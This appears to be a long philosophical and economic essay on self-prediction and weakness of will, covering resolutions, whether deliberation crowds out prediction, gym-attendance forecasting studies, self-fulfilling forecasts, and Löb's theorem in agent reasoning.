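White is less sure about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because it will save her $10 if she relapses. The constraint allows this, since someone certain to quit would also have no objection to saving money. Keeping the packet still seems wrong, because having it in the house makes quitting harder. White considers a further rule telling people to ignore or discount such savings when an act supports their self-control. Weighing the expected saving against the value of quitting may be enough without this rule. If Patty has an 80 per cent chance of relapsing,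 throwing the packet away loses her $8 on average. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her, she should throw it away even if that raises her chance of quitting by only a tenth of a percentage point.

### When the forecast and the decision agree

Most of this debate concerns people who expect to let themselves down. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, starts instead with people who expect to do what they think they should. A woman may be certain she will marry her partner, for the same reasons her best friend is certain of it. She still has to decide to marry him, and her certainty does not prevent her from deciding.

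Hieronymi distinguishes the question of whether one will do something from the question of whether to do it. Evidence answers the first, just as it would if the question were about somebody else, but only reasons for acting can settle the second. In her example, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will make him decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, but to walk intentionally he must still decide to, and he will decide because of the sunshine or the exercise, not because of the chip.

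Some philosophers infer that a person cannot be certain of an act while deciding whether to do it, or can be certain only by switching to another point of view. Hieronymi thinks they confuse being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness and no way to change that chance, so she has no decision to make about it even though the outcome is uncertain. The bride's wedding is certain, but it still depends on her decision.

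A critic could say that the bride is certain only because she has already made up her mind. To answer this, Hieronymi describes a woman whose best friend predicts that she will adopt a child. The woman believes her friend, but does not yet find her own reasons for adopting convincing. As she gradually becomes convinced, she does not need to set the prediction aside, and if anything would become more confident that her friend knows her well.

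If confidence in oneself can coexist with deciding, it can also be a reason for deciding. A whistleblower may come forward partly because she knows she won't back down, and Ainslie's drinker may refuse tonight's drink because he trusts himself to refuse the next one. Nobody accuses them of evading responsibility. Hieronymi concludes that the professor's mistake, if he makes one, cannot simply be that he relies on a prediction of what he will do. His problem is that he expects to do something other than what he now thinks best, which she calls a disunity and considers an ordinary form of weak will.

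Hieronymi also disagrees with Marušić about what a bad record shows. The professor's record can be evidence that he is unreliable rather than that the task is difficult, since writing the review might be the easiest way to get a good one published if only he could rely on himself. Unreliability has different remedies from difficulty. He can make a bet that he will lose if he doesn't write the review, or he can decline to write it. He could also accept and resolve harder to prove the forecast wrong, but Hieronymi thinks that would be irresponsible. She has more sympathy for Oedipus when he resists the prophecy that he will kill his father, because his resolve never wavered and the Fates had to trick him.

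### The gambler's resolution

Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who, afraid of ruin and of disappointing his family, sincerely resolves to stop. The next day he approaches the gaming table and "suddenly sees all his resolutions melt away". He remembers yesterday's fear, but it no longer holds him back, and he sits down to play. On Hieronymi's reading, he had treated his decision as though it could settle the future without further effort from him. This is the opposite mistake to that of the man with the windfall, who acts as though predicting what he will do means he doesn't have to decide.

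In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun argues that the gambler is irrational to play even though he has changed his mind about what is best and so is not acting against his current judgement. One evening's gambling may not wreck his plans either, provided that he stops again tomorrow. But on Sun's view, resolving gave him a new reason not to play, much as a promise would, and he overlooks that reason at the table. She gives the example of a friend who is doing yoga at six in the morning and explains that she told herself last night she would. At that hour the benefits of yoga mean little to the friend, but she can remember her resolution and act on it.

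John Broome's bootstrapping objection is that people cannot create reasons from nothing. Suppose someone has no reason for or against an act and happens to decide on it. If deciding gave her a reason, she would now have most reason to do it, and it seems implausible that merely making up her mind could do that. Worse, a thief might make stealing rational by resolving to steal.

Sun answers that promises create reasons too, and nobody raises this objection against them. A promise to meet a friend at the airport lapses if the airline cancels his flight, and a resolution can lapse when circumstances change too. Philosophers disagree about whether a promise to do something immoral creates any reason to do it, but neither view implies that the promise makes the act right. Similarly, someone who resolves to watch television when she knows she should finish her manuscript gets at most a weak reason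 to watch, and her reasons for working outweigh it.

This handles the thief better than Broome's original case, where a weak reason has no opposing reason to outweigh. Sun could accept that result, since a promise to do something otherwise pointless also gives the promiser a reason to do it. But the recipient of a promise can insist on it or release the promiser. The gambler is both promiser and recipient, so if he can release himself at the table, he loses his reason when he needs it.

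Holton avoids bootstrapping by analysing a resolution as two intentions, one to act and another not to let anything deflect the first. Neither is supposed to create a new reason. *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023) reports Alida Liberman's objection that whatever tempts someone to abandon the first intention will also tempt her to abandon the second. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, strengthened by wanting to be a person who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort doubts that this desire would survive temptation either, because temptation makes some reasons vivid and others faint, and recommends developing a character that is not tempted. That may be wise, but it would take too long to help the gambler tonight.

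### Betting on what one is about to do

The gambler might also predict at the table that he will play. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that he cannot do this while he is deciding. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, on which someone choosing between options cannot be certain which she will choose, from a strong version, on which she cannot assign them any probabilities.

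One argument for the strong version is that the probabilities would be useless. In White's example, someone wondering whether to get up thinks she will probably stay in bed, and takes this as a reason to get up. As she is persuaded, staying in bed becomes less likely and the reason disappears. It also wouldn't make sense for her to stay in bed because she probably will, since she can make that prediction false by getting up.

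Spohn's argument is about betting. Someone who thinks an event has a probability of 0.45 should regard 45 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it happens. Suppose a diner is choosing between white wine, which is worth $10 to her, and red, which is worth $8. Before she orders, someone offers her one of two bets that she will drink red.

| Price of the bet | Payment if she drinks red | Price per dollar of payment | Value of red with the bet | What she does |
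|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $12 | 75 cents | 8 + 3 = $11 | Buys the bet and drinks red |
| $1 | $2 | 50 cents | 8 + 1 = $9 | Refuses the bet and drinks white |

She buys the bet with the worse odds and refuses the one with the better odds because she cares only whether the net gain is more than the $2 by which she prefers white. No single probability of drinking red could explain both decisions, so if probabilities are just betting rates, she has no probability for drinking red.

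The weak point is the link between probability and betting. The bet gives the diner a new reason to drink red, so it changes the choice whose probability it is supposed to measure. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), James Joyce argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Rabinowicz suggests that someone might have a probability that never shows up in her bets. He also points out that Spohn's argument assumes she is certain that she will choose whatever is best for her once she has bet, which is already a prediction of her own choice.

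Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, finds the thesis implausible from the start. A diner who has not yet ordered can surely tell that she is more likely to have red wine than a shot of petrol. If someone is choosing between two universities and one dean adds $10,000 to his offer, it is natural for her to think she is now more likely to go there, even though she is still deciding. The thesis would also rule out some predictions about other people. If a man choosing between Iraq and Italy knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the thesis implies that he cannot estimate how likely she is to worry.

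Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers Rabinowicz and maintains the thesis. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek refuted some poor arguments but overlooked the most plausible version of the view. The dispute matters less to someone who has to choose than one might expect. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* explains that Joyce agrees people should never do something because they are likely to do it. He sees no need to ban people from assigning probabilities to their own acts, because under CDT and EDT the expected value of an act does not depend on how likely one is to do it. The post adds an exception for Bob, a rebel who has a reason to consider predictions because he enjoys defying them.

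Levi applies his thesis only to the choice a person is making now. In May, when the professor answers the editor, he may therefore estimate how likely he is to write in June and use that estimate to decide whether to accept. In June, the estimate has no bearing on whether he should start writing, so he cannot use it as a reason not to.

In one of Hájek's examples, he is deciding on a Tuesday between pizza and Chinese food, and believes he will make the same choice next Tuesday because he will have the same reasons. If he cannot assign a probability to tonight's choice, he cannot assign one to next week's either. Hájek counts this against the thesis, but it also suggests that some later choices are not separate from the present one.

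### Whether June's self will reason as May's does

A follower of CDT treats her present act as open and her later acts as facts to forecast, except where she can influence them. A follower of FDT treats the output of his present decision procedure as open, wherever and whenever that procedure runs, and everything else as fact. If Hájek will use the same reasoning to choose dinner on both Tuesdays, he settles both dinners tonight. A sudden craving is a fact to him even if he feels it while deciding, because it does not come from his procedure. The FDT formula sets the output instead of forecasting it, so followers of FDT do not need to resolve the dispute between Levi and Hájek.

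The professor has to estimate the probability *s* that his June self will run the procedure he is running in May. Suppose the procedure recommends writing. He writes with probability 0.9 if his June self runs it, allowing for illness and accidents, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

Accepting: 10 × (0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)) = 1 + 8*s*

Declining: 6

He should accept when *s* is above 0.625. When *s* is 1 he reasons much as a possibilist would, and when it is 0 he reasons like an actualist. FDT therefore supports neither optimism nor pessimism about his later conduct as a general rule.

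This differs from asking what he can secure by forming an intention. The professor might forget his intention and still write, because his June self looks at the book and the deadline and reaches the same conclusion. Or he might secure the review with a bet, even though his June self reasons differently and writes only to avoid losing money. A follower of FDT would also take the bet's influence into account, but as an ordinary effect of what he does in May.

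The professor can easily overestimate *s*, because his June self may have learned decision theory from the same books and still want something else, as the woman on the sofa did on Wednesday. His June self may also never consider the question, since procrastinators often answer one email after another until evening. If his June self never runs the procedure, the professor cannot settle what happens by choosing its output in May.

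His record can help him estimate *s*. Suppose he starts with *s* at 0.5 and assumes that his later selves share his procedure this year if and only if they did last year. He then recalls that last year he accepted a review and failed to write it. The probability of that failure was 0.1 if his later selves shared the procedure and 0.9 if they didn't, so *s* falls to 0.1. Accepting is now worth only 1.8, and he should decline. Under FDT he should treat his procedure's output as open, but he shouldn't assume that his later selves share the procedure.

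His record is a weaker guide to what he will do if he has since changed how he reasons, as Mowshowitz had on the day he first walked past the pizza shop. The professor could claim such a change if he had never before asked who would be sitting at his desk in June, but not if he asked last year, decided that this time would be different and still wrote nothing.

The gambler's position at the table is simpler, because he is deliberating now and does not have to guess whether a later self will. Yesterday's resolution does not stop him from playing, as he has discovered, and his prediction that he will play gives him no reason to play. If he will reason the same way on other evenings, a follower of FDT in his place would be choosing for those evenings too, and would compare a life of gambling with a life without it. He can do this only if he still cares about ruin and about his family while he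 is at the table.

The professor can also shorten the gap between deciding and doing. If the editor will wait a week for an answer, the professor can start the review before he replies. If he has three good pages by Friday, he will have much better evidence about *s* than any amount of reflection in May would give him, and if he has none, he can decline without letting anyone down.

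## Gym members and others who forecast their own conduct

Professor Procrastinate had to estimate how likely he was to write the review, and his decision could be no better than that estimate. Economists have measured how accurate such estimates are, most often in gyms, where members pay in advance for exercise they intend to do and swipe a card at each visit. On average, people expect to go far more often than they do. Many seem to know they lack willpower but underestimate how much.

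### What members pay for each visit

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. At two of the clubs, a monthly contract at full price cost between $70 and $85 and renewed automatically until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after twelve months. People could also pay $12 for a single visit or $100 for a ten-visit pass.

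DellaVigna and Malmendier looked separately at 866 monthly members who paid at least $70, to exclude people whose employers paid part of the fee. In their first six months these members paid $75.26 a month on average and came 4.36 times, so each visit cost them $17.27, compared with $10 for a pass. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership they lost $614 on average, out of $1,423 spent.

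A monthly fee of $75 is cheaper than the pass for anyone who goes at least eight times a month, and the members may have expected to go that often. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 people in a Californian shopping mall how often they would visit their gym in the following month. The average answer was 9.5, which would make the cost of each visit about $7.90. DellaVigna and Malmendier compare these answers with the 4.17 visits a month in the clubs' records, but the people surveyed were not the New England members, and nobody checked how often they went. The survey therefore makes overconfidence plausible but doesn't measure any one person's error.

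Someone who knows her own weakness might also choose the monthly fee. With a pass, each visit uses up $10, which gives her another reason to stay at home when she is tired. Once she has paid for the month, the next visit is free. On this reading, the average member pays about $32 a month more than the pass would have cost her so that her later self will be more willing to go, and her forecast may be accurate.

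DellaVigna and Malmendier's main evidence against this reading is that members were slow to cancel. Monthly members kept paying for an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187, although they could cancel by sending a letter. One in five waited at least four months. Suppose a member would pay $10 to avoid the nuisance of cancelling, the $70 monthly fee comes to $2.33 a day, and the member values everything after today at 0.7 of its full value.

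Cancelling today: a cost of $10

Cancelling tomorrow: 0.7 × ($10 + $2.33) = $8.63

Cancelling in two days: 0.7 × ($10 + $4.67) = $10.27

Suppose a gym member would rather cancel her membership tomorrow than today. If she believes she will do it tomorrow, she waits, and the next day she faces the same choice. If she knew she would still be waiting in two days, she would cancel now. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's fuller calculation, the hassle of cancelling varies from day to day. Members who foresee their own delays cancel within 15 days on average, even if they weigh the future only half as much as the present. Members who don't foresee their delays take more than 60 days when they weigh the future 0.7 times as much as the present. Real members took about that long.

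Other explanations account for some of the facts. Forgetful members would cancel late, but those who knew they were forgetful should have avoided a contract that renews automatically. Sales staff may have pushed the monthly contract, but one health insurer gave its customers a written choice between a discount on the flat fee and visits at $6 each, and those who took a monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier cannot tell whether members overrated their self-control or their efficiency (their ability to get useful chores done). Either error would explain both their choice of contract and their delay in cancelling. If a single error caused both, members who paid more per visit should also have cancelled later. They tended to, but the correlation was only about 0.19.

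### Forecasts and conduct in the same people

Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, compared forecasts with attendance for 111 students and staff at Berkeley who did not exercise regularly at a gym. They asked each person how often she would go in certain weeks later in the term. They also found out how much she would pay for a coupon that earned her between $1 and $7 for each day she went. Someone who would pay $6 for a $2-a-day coupon presumably expects to go about three times, so the price can be used as a second forecast.

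The subjects forecast between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they made. A month later, just before the weeks they were forecasting, they still predicted two to four times as many. The coupon prices implied similar errors. Subjects who knew they needed an incentive to go should have paid more for the coupons than their forecasts implied. They paid slightly less, so Acland and Levy conclude that they were largely unaware that they needed one.

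Part of the error may have come from the students not yet knowing how busy the term would be, rather than from anything to do with willpower. Their forecasts fell by about 0.7 visits a week between the first and second rounds of questions, and they fell just as much when Acland and Levy compared only forecasts made equally far ahead.

Acland and Levy also paid half of their subjects $100 for going to the gym twice a week for a month, and reported that this created a habit the subjects had failed to foresee. A later *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* traces this result to misreported estimates and finds no habit in the corrected ones, so the subjects were right not to expect one. The criticism does not affect the finding that subjects overestimated how often they would go.

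The largest of these experiments also shows the error most clearly. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, most of whom already used it. On average, the members forecast that they would make 11.5 visits over the next four weeks without payment, but those who were not paid made 7.2. They forecast 17.7 visits if they were paid $7 a visit, but those who were paid that amount made 13.3.

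The error was almost the same in both cases. Members expected the payment to add 6.2 visits and it added 6.1, so they predicted the effect of the payment accurately but were wrong about how often they would go without it. Their records showed an average of 6.9 visits in the previous four weeks. If they had predicted that figure again, their average error would have been 0.3 visits instead of 4.3.

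Seeing the record did not help much, though. When Carrera and colleagues first gave some members information about their past attendance, the members' forecasts did not change. Also telling members that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would come lowered their forecasts, but they were still too high. Perhaps the members thought their record reflected an unusually bad month, as the professor might think of last year's unwritten review.

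### How much of the weakness people foresee

We can compare how often a gym member would like to go, how often she expects to go and how often she actually goes. If her preferences never change, all three agree. If they change and she is fully aware of it, she correctly expects to go less often than she would like. If she is only partly aware of it, all three differ.

Carrera and colleagues measured the gap between how often members wished to go to the gym and how often they expected to go by asking what they would pay for incentives. A member who expects to go 13 times and is content with that should value an extra $1 per visit at about $13. With a $1 incentive, members expected to make 12.92 visits on average, yet they would pay $18.30 for it. The first dollar may have appealed to them for other reasons, such as wanting to look keen. But even when it was left out, members valued each extra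 visit the incentives would produce at $1.78 beyond the money they would receive, so they must have expected to go less often than they wished.

From these answers and the members' attendance, Carrera and colleagues estimated a model with the quasi-hyperbolic discounting that Bénabou and Tirole also use. A visit brings later benefits worth $9.66. When the moment comes, the average member values those benefits at only 0.55 of their worth, but beforehand she believes that she will value them at 0.84. Her behaviour then depends on how much effort the visit takes that day:

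- She wants in advance to go whenever the effort is worth less than $9.66.
- She expects to go whenever it is worth less than 0.84 × $9.66 = $8.11.
- She goes only when it is worth less than 0.55 × $9.66 = $5.31.

On a day when going feels like a loss of $9, she wants beforehand to go but correctly expects to stay at home. On a day when it feels like a loss of $7, she expects to go but stays at home. She foresees about 36 per cent of her bias towards the present, calculated as (1 − 0.84)/(1 − 0.55). The fuller information about past attendance and overestimation raised this share from 30 to 49 per cent.

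Someone who overestimates how often she will go to the gym may have misjudged her willpower, or may only have overlooked things like colds and late trains. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, avoided much of this difficulty by paying people to do tedious transcription. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted their own future choices. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which corresponds to valuing later costs and benefits at 0.83 times immediate ones. Augenblick and Rabin estimated from individual predictions that participants understood only 9 to 18 per cent of this bias.

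Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, ran a similar experiment online over three days and found that participants predicted their own behaviour more accurately. The 80 participants assigned 14 per cent more tasks to later days than to the same day, and predicted a difference about three-quarters as large. They discounted later effort by a factor of 0.70 and believed they would discount it by a factor of 0.80. But the sample was small, and the difference between predicted and actual bias was not statistically significant. Predicting one's behaviour tomorrow is also presumably easier than predicting it next week. The study estimated impatience about work separately from impatience about money, and found little sign of bias about money. Augenblick and Rabin had assumed the two were equal.

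| Experiment | Participants | Share of present bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Acland and Levy | 111 students and staff who rarely exercised | about 33% |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 100 people doing transcription over seven weeks | 9–18% |
| Carrera and colleagues | 1,248 gym members | about 36% |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 80 people doing transcription over three days | 57–67% |

Each figure comes from a model with its own assumptions, so the ranking of the experiments means little. Other kinds of optimism can also look like ignorance of one's own will in these estimates, as with the busy Berkeley students. Still, all four suggest that people recognize some of their weakness but miss a good deal of it. Cerrone and colleagues cite a possible reason. Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky found that people who over-reported their past gym visits were also less aware of their inconsistency. Someone who judges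 her reliability from memory may therefore be relying on an inflated record.

### Paying to be held to a forecast

A person who expects to fall short can take out a commitment contract, under which she loses money unless she meets a target. Carrera and colleagues offered their gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so nobody who cared only about money would choose it. Yet 49 per cent chose it, as did 64 per cent when the target was 8 visits and 32 per cent when it was 16.

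The contract made people exercise more. Carrera and colleagues randomly assigned some members the conditional $80, which added 3.51 visits for those who had wanted the contract and 4.04 for those who would have preferred the certain money. But 35 per cent of the people who wanted the contract missed the target and got nothing.

It was also a bad bargain for the average person who chose it. She would otherwise have skipped the extra visit, so in the model above, avoiding the effort must be worth at least $5.31 to her. The visit benefits her by $9.66, so her net gain is at most $4.35.

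Gain from extra visits: at most 3.51 × $4.35 = $15.27

Expected loss of money: 0.35 × $80 = $28

She loses nearly $13 even on these generous assumptions. Carrera and colleagues put the average loss at $18.69, partly because people put off their visits and then crammed too many into the last days. The forfeited money can benefit others, and the researchers estimate that society gains modestly. Offering all members a simple payment for every visit would do far more good for the same increase in attendance.

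People may take such contracts without having forecast their own weakness. Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. In a later version of the paper, they report that about half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Few people can want to be held to both, so many had probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them or felt that they ought to accept a challenge. Telling members about their overoptimism reduced demand for contracts to go more by 8 percentage points. This makes sense if a contract looks safe to someone who is sure she will make 12 visits and risky to someone who has just learned that she will probably make seven.

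*When Commitment Fails* describes another field experiment, which offered people on low incomes an account with regular instalments, a personal savings plan and a penalty for default, which they chose themselves. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

Partial awareness could lead to this mistake. Suppose a saver has the same weakness and beliefs as the average gym member, and an instalment feels like a loss of 10 on the day but is worth 11 later.

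Shortfall she expects: 10 − 0.84 × 11 = 0.76

Shortfall she will feel: 10 − 0.55 × 11 = 3.95

She accepts a penalty of 1, which she thinks is enough, then skips the instalment and pays the penalty. If she had known herself fully, she would have chosen a penalty of 4 or more and never had to pay it. She would also have done better believing she was perfectly reliable, because she would then have accepted no penalty and lost only the savings when she defaulted. So a little self-knowledge can leave a person worse off than none if it leads her to choose a commitment that is too weak.

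Taylor's home gym carries a similar risk. At $600, it was worth buying if the probability of using it was above 0.6. If the buyer puts that probability at 0.8 and overestimates it by as much as Carrera's gym members did, the true probability is 0.5 and she should not buy the gym.

### How asking for a forecast can change the conduct

Acland and Levy point out that rewarding a gym member for predicting her visits correctly gives her a reason to make the prediction come true. She might even predict more visits than she expects to make, so that the reward will get her to go. They know of no accepted solution. They asked for direct predictions without rewarding accuracy, and checked the answers against the coupon prices. Cerrone and colleagues paid 20 pence if one randomly drawn prediction came within two jobs of the participant's later choice. They kept the sum small so that nobody could use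 it as a commitment device. They also did not remind participants of their predictions, in case people felt they should act consistently.

Asking people whether they will do something may change what they do, even when their answer has no consequences. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. Asking a woman whether she will exercise brings exercise to mind, and once she has said yes, she may not want to prove herself wrong. This would bring her conduct closer to her forecast. People who make resolutions privately might therefore predict their conduct even less accurately than those who tell a researcher.

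Forecasting their attendance seems to have had little effect on how often Carrera's gym members went. They averaged 6.9 visits in the four weeks before answering the questions, and they forecast an average of 11.5 for the next four weeks. Those who received no payment then averaged 7.2. This is only a rough check, because everyone answered the questions and attendance might have changed anyway.

What it means for a self-forecast to be accurate depends on how strongly the forecast affects behavior. Suppose a woman would go to the gym seven times if nobody asked, and each visit she forecasts beyond seven makes her go another tenth of a visit. If she forecasts 11.5 visits, she goes 7.45 times, so her forecast is about four too high, and the accurate forecast is still seven. If each extra visit she forecast made her go one more time, forecasts of eight and eleven would both be accurate. She could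 not find the right forecast by studying her habits, because the forecast itself would help determine how often she went.

### The planner's forecast and the restless part's

In the bargain over a free Sunday, the planner and the restless part both have to forecast whether the planner will keep its promise. The gym evidence is relevant mainly to the planner's own forecast. If the planner is as optimistic as most gym members, it will promise sincerely but too often. It can correct for this by relying on its record, or by promising one free Sunday a month when it feels sure that it could manage two. The comparison is imperfect because gym members fail when effort deters them, whereas the planner is tempted to break its promise because it would rather do the chores.

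The bargain depends on the restless part's forecast of the planner, which nobody has yet measured. The people in these experiments answered as whole persons, after reflection, and forecast how far they would give in to something like the restless part.

Even a very accurate forecast might not depend on the choice it predicts. About 87 per cent of the predictions in Cerrone and colleagues' experiment came within two jobs of the participant's later choice, which looks well above the 59 per cent accuracy that made keeping faith worthwhile for the planner. But a participant could often have come that close just by knowing roughly how much she usually did, and a forecast based only on past behaviour does not depend on what the planner will do this Sunday. Carrera and colleagues found that members who forecast more visits also tended to make more, but this too could be because members know how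 keen they are.

A restless part that shared the planner's optimism would trust the planner too readily, which would weaken the planner's reason to keep its promises. However, people may judge others less optimistically than themselves. Cerrone and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants showed a bias toward the present, valuing the future at between 0.82 and 0.86. They expected no such bias in their own choices, but guessed that other people would value the future at 0.87. A restless part might therefore predict the planner better than the planner predicts itself if it regards the planner as someone else. If it relies on the person's general opinion of herself, it would repeat her mistake.

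Researchers could test whether the restless part is a modeller by recording how often people reach for their phones on working evenings. Asking people would be unreliable, since the planner would presumably supply the answers. The researchers could then compare the evenings before promises that people kept with those before promises that they broke. More distraction before the broken promises would suggest that the restless part is a modeller. But a bad week at work could cause both the distraction and the broken promise, so the researchers would have to rule that out first.

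## Getting out of bed and forecasts that make themselves true

Some choices depend on what the person expects to do much more than the gym members' visits seem to have. Suppose a woman wakes in a cold room. If she is sure she will get up, she is already thinking about breakfast and has her feet on the floor before she can object. If she is sure she will stay in bed, she doesn't try. Here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the choice depends on the forecast, and the same person makes both.

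### Three forecasts that come true

Suppose that when she puts her chance of getting up at *p*, her real chance is

f(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

This curve is only an illustration. If she forecasts 0.9, she gets up on 97 per cent of mornings, and if she forecasts 0.3, she gets up on 22 per cent. Both forecasts are wrong. A forecast that comes true when she holds it is a fixed point, where f(*p*) equals *p*:

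*p* − f(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) = 0

The solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1. If she is certain that she will stay in bed or certain that she will get up, she does what she predicted. If she thinks the chances are even, she gets up on half the mornings.

Some of these forecasts are more stable than others. Suppose she starts with a forecast, works out how often she would get up if she believed it, makes that her new forecast, and repeats the process.

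| First forecast | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Each round multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of the curve, which is 6*p*(1 − *p*). At 0 and 1 the slope is 0, so small errors vanish and these forecasts are stable. At 1/2 the slope is 1.5, so errors grow by half each round, and a single discouraging morning could start her forecast falling from 1/2 towards 0.

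She can't choose among the stable forecasts by accuracy alone. Suppose her penalty each morning is the square of the gap between her forecast and what happened, counting getting up as 1 and staying in bed as 0. The penalty is zero if she forecasts 1 and always gets up, or if she forecasts 0 and never does. If she forecasts 1/2, it is 0.25 every morning. She therefore has a reason to avoid the middle, but none to prefer getting up.

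*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with higher stakes. A newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true. The newspaper's average squared penalty would be 0.09 for either 10 or 90 per cent, so it has no reason to choose 10 over 90, even though a forecast of 10 per cent would probably save the bank. A lopsided penalty could break the tie, but it could just as well favour 90 per cent.

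Trying to score well can even make a forecaster dishonest. Suppose another sleeper gets up with probability 0.3 + 0.5*p, where p is his forecast. His only accurate forecast is 0.6, which gives him an average penalty of 0.24. If he forecasts 1 instead, he gets up on 80 per cent of mornings and his average penalty falls to 0.20, although his forecast is now wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence on events. A forecaster can avoid the problem by treating the current frequency as given and matching it, as in the table. But the forecast she settles on then depends on the one she started with, as it did for the two drinkers who differed only in how much they trusted themselves.

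### Proving what one will do

An agent might also become certain that it will do something by proving that it will. Suppose an agent reasons by formal deduction, and its body does whatever the agent proves it will do. By examining its own design, the agent can prove the sentence "If I can prove that I will get up, I will get up." This sentence leaves open whether such a proof exists, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a formal system containing enough arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. The agent therefore proves that it will get up, and gets up.

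Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, I will get up."

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. By checking that proof, the agent can also prove that L is provable. From these two results it can prove that it will get up.
2. The agent already knows that if it can prove that it will get up, it will. So if L is provable, it will get up.
3. This is exactly what L states, so the agent has now proved L.
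4. L is therefore provable, and by step 2 the agent will get up.

The argument works just as well for staying in bed. If the agent could prove "If I can prove that I will stay in bed, I will stay in bed", it would prove that it will stay there. If it could prove both sentences, it would contradict itself. The woman, by contrast, reasons with probabilities, so she can accept that she would get up if she were certain of it and still correctly forecast 0.

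*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses Löb's theorem to show how an agent's reasoning about itself can lead it to a plainly worse option. In the paper's five-and-ten problem, a program designed only to maximize its money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*." If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

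If the program found a proof of the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0," it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, and the program would not take the $10. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. The program can prove this too, and by Löb's theorem it then proves the sentence itself. It takes the $5 because it has proved that it gets $0 if it takes the $10, which is true only because it never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, but the proof is valid, so more reasoning does not correct it.

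An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If the woman is certain that she will stay in bed, she cannot calculate the value of getting up by conditioning on it, because that would mean dividing by zero. She could avoid this by assuming that she sometimes gets up at random, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that conditioning on an act can still bring in misleading correlations with whatever would make the agent perform it. Suppose she has got up at seven only when the smoke alarm went off. All her early mornings have been terrible, so her record suggests that getting up is a mistake, and she collects no evidence to the contrary while she stays in bed.

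Functional decision theory avoids the division by zero because its follower sets the output of her procedure instead of conditioning on it. She still has to work out what would follow from an output she may be able to prove she will not give. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of "what would happen if" do not cover logically impossible suppositions.

### Foreseeing a failure perfectly

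The earlier claim that akrasia is a failure to predict oneself also draws on Löb's theorem. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a forum post, argues that an agent who models her own thoughts well enough is in effect thinking them, so predicting her act amounts to deciding on it. It concludes that akrasia "should not exist, not if you can predict yourself well enough". The post also describes people who improve because they believe they can, and others who never try because they believe they can't. It advises choosing whichever self-fulfilling belief is most productive.

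The woman's curve is a counterexample to the claim about akrasia. When she forecasts 0, she never gets up, so she predicts herself perfectly. One reader objected more generally that a person can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. The writer replied that perfect self-knowledge leaves no room for asking what would happen if one acted differently. The reader answered that he could know every move a chess program would make and still ask what would happen if it made a different one.

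The reader's answer is convincing when applied to people, who can compare two mornings without deriving a contradiction from the one that won't happen. The writer then fell back on a weaker claim, that a person's akrasia is part of the world and that failing to plan around it is a failure of knowledge. That is sometimes true, since a woman who foresees that she will stay in bed can put her alarm clock across the room. But the clock gets her up by changing her mornings, which her foresight alone would not have done.

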